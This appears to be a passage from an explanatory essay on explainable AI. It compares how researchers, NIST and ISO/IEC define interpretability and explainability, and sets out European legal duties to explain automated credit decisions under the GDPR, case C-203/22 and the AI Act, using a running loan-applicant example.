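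Some questions also concern the model's training. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) distinguishes explanations of how a model used its inputs from explanations of how its training produced it. In one of its examples, an image recogniser in a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A heatmap shows which part of the turtle mattered, but the people in charge also want to know what in the training led to the mistake, because that may show where else it will occur. Similarly, the formula shows the loan officer that a late payment subtracts 0.8, but he would need the bank's past records to find out why the weight isn't 0.4.

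### Interpretability and explainability

Researchers disagree about whether the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" distinguish a narrower concept from the broader aims of explainable AI. Zhong sorts the literature into three positions. The first treats interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability, on the grounds that a model with transparent workings can explain its outputs by default. The second holds that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that some interpretable models don't yield valid explanations. The third uses the words interchangeably, which is common in surveys and applied work.

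The first two positions both imply that every explainable model is interpretable, since this follows if interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability. They differ on whether every interpretable model is also explainable, which is true under the first position, at least by default, but not necessarily under the second.

Anyone can read the weights of the model with 500 features, so it is interpretable in the sense of being transparent. But a list of 500 weights doesn't explain to an applicant why the bank refused her. Calling the model explainable by default overlooks that someone still has to select and summarise the relevant weights, and may do it badly.

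Whether explainability requires interpretability also depends on what "interpretability" means. If it means transparency, local explanations don't require it. A bank can run a neural network once with our applicant's debt set to 12 and find that it would have approved the applicant, even if nobody understands the network. If interpretability means that users have cues, explainability requires it almost by definition, because an explanation that people understand is a cue.

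In *GFGE*, Zhong proposes to separate interpretability from explainability according to who does what. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, such as a model or an account of it. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account that makes an outcome understandable. He draws on the distinction between "sense-reading" and "sense-giving" in knowledge management research. "Giving users cues" involves both, since the bank gives the cue and the applicant has to make sense of it. This may be why it is so easy to assume that an applicant has understood a letter because the bank has sent it.

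Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) draw the line differently in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They take interpretability to concern a model's structure and explainability to concern its scientific content. A model is interpretable if people can follow, or at least approximate, how it gets from input to output. It is explainable if they can then connect what they have found to existing knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because the equation would have the same form, but the law would be wrong about our universe.

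Explainability comes after interpretability and is harder to achieve. Researchers can often see which patterns a layer of an image network responds to but cannot match them to anything in physics. Gambhir and colleagues argue that a model generally can't be explainable without being interpretable, because one has to identify some of its behaviour before relating that behaviour to domain knowledge. This understanding can be partial, so a fast neural network that imitates a physical simulation can be explainable even if its inner workings remain opaque, as long as scientists know where it is valid and understand its failures in terms of the physics.

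The pneumonia model illustrates both steps. Reading its negative weight on asthma was interpretation in this sense. Connecting that weight to the intensive care that asthmatic patients received was explanation, which required doctors. The newsgroup classifier illustrates only the first step, because the word "Posting" influenced its output but had no connection with religion.

The definition in terms of cues is mostly limited to the physicists' first step, because a cue can show what the model did and why without showing that the model's pattern makes sense. This helps the applicant, who is entitled to know about bad reasons as well as good ones, but it is a limitation for a scientist, who usually wants to learn about galaxies rather than about the network that classified them.

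### How NIST and ISO use the words

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing the risks of AI. Transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what this means to the user. NIST is revising the framework.

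The definition in terms of cues covers "what" and "why", so in wording it combines transparency with interpretability, but NIST uses "why" in a different sense. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), the NIST report that distinguishes interpretation from explanation, ties interpretation to the purpose of the system and the goals of the user. Explanation describes the mechanism that produced the output. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that its software detected an irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

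Broniatowski gives an example similar to our applicant's, in which an algorithm recommends rejecting someone who wants to rent a home. An explanation would give the equation and its coefficients, put in the applicant's values, and show that the result falls below the threshold. An interpretation would be that the applicant looks like a risk because they have no rental history, and that they should establish one. The applicant can use the interpretation without knowing anything about machine learning.

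He bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store both the exact details of what they see and a simple "gist" of its meaning, and prefer to decide using the least precise version that still makes a meaningful difference. The gist can give more insight than the details. In one of his examples, two programs sort online accounts into two equally common classes. The first is right 52.4% of the time and the second 26.7%. A novice would choose the first, but an expert sees that it is essentially guessing, and that reversing every answer of the second would make it right 73.3% of the time.

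The theory is a good reason not to send every applicant an equation. But a gist can be false, as when our applicant concluded that the bank rejects anyone who has ever paid late. The rental case blurs the line between the two categories, because Broniatowski also gives "you don't have a rental history" as what a human would say when asked for a causal explanation.

Under NIST's definitions, "income added 2.0, debt took off 1.5, the late payment took off 0.8" is an explanation because it describes how the model reached its output. Earlier sections treated it as the answer to "why". The cue-based definition therefore covers most of what NIST calls explainability, but it covers what NIST calls interpretability only when users can also learn from a cue what the output means for them.

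NIST's usage is also nearly the reverse of the physicists'. The table shows where two statements about our applicant fall under each usage discussed here.

| Source | "The late payment took off 0.8" | "Late payers default more often, so the bank sees you as a risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Gambhir and colleagues | Interpretability | Explainability |
| Broniatowski, for NIST | Explainability | Interpretability |
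| Zhong | Explainability when the bank states it, interpretability when she understands it | The same |
| ISO/IEC | Explainability | Explainability, if this is a reason for the system's behaviour |

The last row refers to TS 6254, a technical specification that the two main international standards bodies published jointly in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It defines an AI system as explainable if a particular group of people can understand the reasons for what it does. ISO/IEC acknowledge that some people call this interpretability and use "explainability" for something else, but they choose not to make that distinction. They also divide the ambiguous term "black box" into two terms. A "closed box" gives outsiders access only to its outputs, while an "opaque box" is not intelligible in itself. The bank's formula is a closed box to our applicant, and a large neural network is an opaque box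 even to its developer.

This definition is very close to the one in terms of cues, because both depend on a particular audience coming to understand something. A widely cited survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had already included the audience, defining an explainable AI as one that, given an audience, produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand.

ISO/IEC are more permissive about what counts as a reason. It can be a "rationale", the information on which the system based its decision, or a "justification", information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose a bank's neural network refuses an applicant because of a pattern in her spending, and she also exceeds a debt limit in the bank's written policy. A letter citing the limit could count as an explanation because the limit is a sufficient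 reason for refusal, even though the network didn't use the policy. She might then pay off her debts and be refused again because of her spending.

The specification also allows explanations for end users to put comprehension and the user's control over the result above faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Its wording doesn't clearly distinguish leaving out detail, which is reasonable, from giving a reason the system didn't use, which is dangerous.

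*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), another NIST report, makes this distinction more firmly. Its first principle is that a system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The other three are that the intended audience should be able to understand these explanations, that the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and that the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident. Phillips and colleagues note that the first principle sets no standard of quality, so a useless or false explanation could satisfy it. They also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. For example, "Refused because of a late payment" may accurately explain a refusal that was a mistake.

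The principles are stricter than the definition in terms of cues, which doesn't separately require cues to be correct. The fourth principle also requires a system to stay within its limits, which cues don't ensure. If a typist enters our applicant's income as 400 instead of 40, a cue will accurately report the inflated score. A system that stayed within its limits would not score an income far outside the records the bank fitted it to.

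### What European law requires

A legal duty to explain is a useful test of the definition because it is enforceable. The main one in Europe is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 15, a person subject to a decision made solely by automated means, with legal or similarly significant effects, can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71, an introductory passage, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision itself, but recitals aren't binding, and lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed.

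The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled this on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so merely sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

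The letter suggested earlier for our applicant could meet this standard. It lists her data and their contributions and adds a counterfactual, which closely fits the Court's suggestion. It is doubtful that the formula alone would be enough, because although it is simple, with only three terms, many applicants would not know what to do with it.

Because of the word "actually", the judgment requires an explanation to be faithful as well as understandable, as does a sensible reading of the definition in terms of cues. A letter that gave a short employment history as the reason would be concise and intelligible, but it would fail because the bank never applied that principle. The letter about the debt limit would also fail if the network had refused her because of her spending. Sheh and Monteath had reached a similar view. They think that a service robot explaining an odd route to a passer-by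 can give whatever plausible reason the person will most easily accept, but that compliance with laws such as the GDPR requires reasons drawn from the decision process. They add that the person receiving an explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is.

American credit law has the same emphasis. Broniatowski quotes the rule that a lender must disclose its principal reasons for refusing credit and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

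Companies often reply that their models are trade secrets. In C-203/22, the Court held that a company claiming this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. An applicant may therefore not see everything, but the bank can't decide alone what she sees. When a decision is fully automated, Article 22 of the GDPR also generally entitles her to have a human intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the result. Cues about what the model did and why help her use these rights but don't replace them.

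The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The bank might dispute whether such a simple formula counts as an AI system. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations deploying them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. As in DARPA's programme, the user here is whoever works with the system's output, in this case the bank and its staff.

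Article 86 lets the applicant ask for a clear and meaningful explanation if the bank relies on the system's output for a decision that significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. It could matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision, because the GDPR's rules are mainly about decisions without human involvement.

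Cues about a model cannot show the system's role in a decision. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing an applicant. The officer might read her file and agree, or he might click "accept" on every recommendation. The contributions to her score would be the same in both cases, but her grounds for complaint would be quite different. To answer her, the bank would have to describe its procedure as well as its model.

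The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, and during 2026 both the Parliament and the Council backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as credit scoring. The Commission's proposal did not change the date for Article 86, so the right to an explanation may apply before the requirements on the systems. A bank should check the current text of the Act for each article.

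### Whether the field needs a new paradigm

Some researchers think explainable AI cannot deliver what DARPA wanted from it. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with 49 authors, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call for a change of paradigm. They object to post hoc explanations of complex models when these are meant to win or calibrate end users' trust. They accept readable models and agree that developers find explanation tools useful for debugging.

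The paper's evidence is partly empirical. It cites a review by Hoffman of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021, chosen from 165 articles because they produced actual explanations. Most of the explanations were shallow, and developers made the least use of the kind that helped people most, in which the system and the user adapt to each other through interaction. The paper also cites an experiment with 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they received advice from a biased AI system with explanations. The explanations didn't protect the clinicians from bad advice, but the experiment doesn't show that the explanations did any harm, because the advice alone could account for the drop.

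Afroogh and colleagues argue on conceptual grounds that explanations for end users can't be both truthful and useful, however much effort goes into them. A "deep" explanation is faithful to the model's workings but too complicated for most users. A "superficial" one is easy to understand, but it leaves out or falsifies what the model did and gives people a false sense of understanding.

Instead, they would have communities of experts test and certify AI systems, much as medicine does with drugs. Doctors have prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades because trials have shown that it works, although nobody completely understands how. Interpretability research would continue, but for people who study the models. The proposal also includes a more rigorous theory of what AI systems can be said to know, and systems that adapt to the communities using them.

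The call for verification is persuasive. Two of DARPA's six questions, about when a system succeeds and when it fails, require test results, which heatmaps don't provide. The dilemma is less persuasive. "With a debt of 12 you would have got the loan" is short, useful to the applicant and exactly true of the model, however complicated the model is. It is incomplete but not false. Phillips and colleagues allowed for this in 2021 by letting the required accuracy of an explanation vary with its level of detail. A neuroscience professor can describe a finding differently to a colleague, a student and a parent without misleading any of them. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to judge faithfulness by degrees, for a particular model and task, also supports this view.

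Part of the dilemma also comes from the paper's definitions. Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI as the use of a second, approximate model or of scores for the importance of variables. They add that if the second model were completely faithful, the first would not be a black box and would need no explaining. Under these definitions, no one can ever know that an explanation of a black box is faithful. But the definitions exclude counterfactuals, as well as tests in which researchers confirmed some explanations by intervening on models' internal activity. Stefan Haufe, who co-wrote the paper, has elsewhere proposed to repair the field by stating formally what an explanation must get right, which assumes that some explanations can do so.

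The paper also takes trust as the main aim of DARPA's programme, and counts it as a failure when explanations lower people's trust by revealing a system's limits. But Gunning and Aha wanted *appropriate* trust, where users know when to doubt a system. An explanation succeeds by that standard if it makes a loan officer doubt a bad recommendation. Afroogh and colleagues concede that one could see it this way.

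They also argue that a system that was always right would need no explanation in practice. This may hold for a system that identifies birds. For a loan, though, being right could mean only that the model correctly predicts who will repay. An applicant refused on a correct forecast might still want to know whether the bank had counted her neighbourhood against her, or what she could change before next year.

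Certification is weakest on individual cases. It can show that a model is reliable across thousands of applicants, which regulators and banks need to know, but it won't reveal that a clerk mistakenly recorded a late payment for one applicant.
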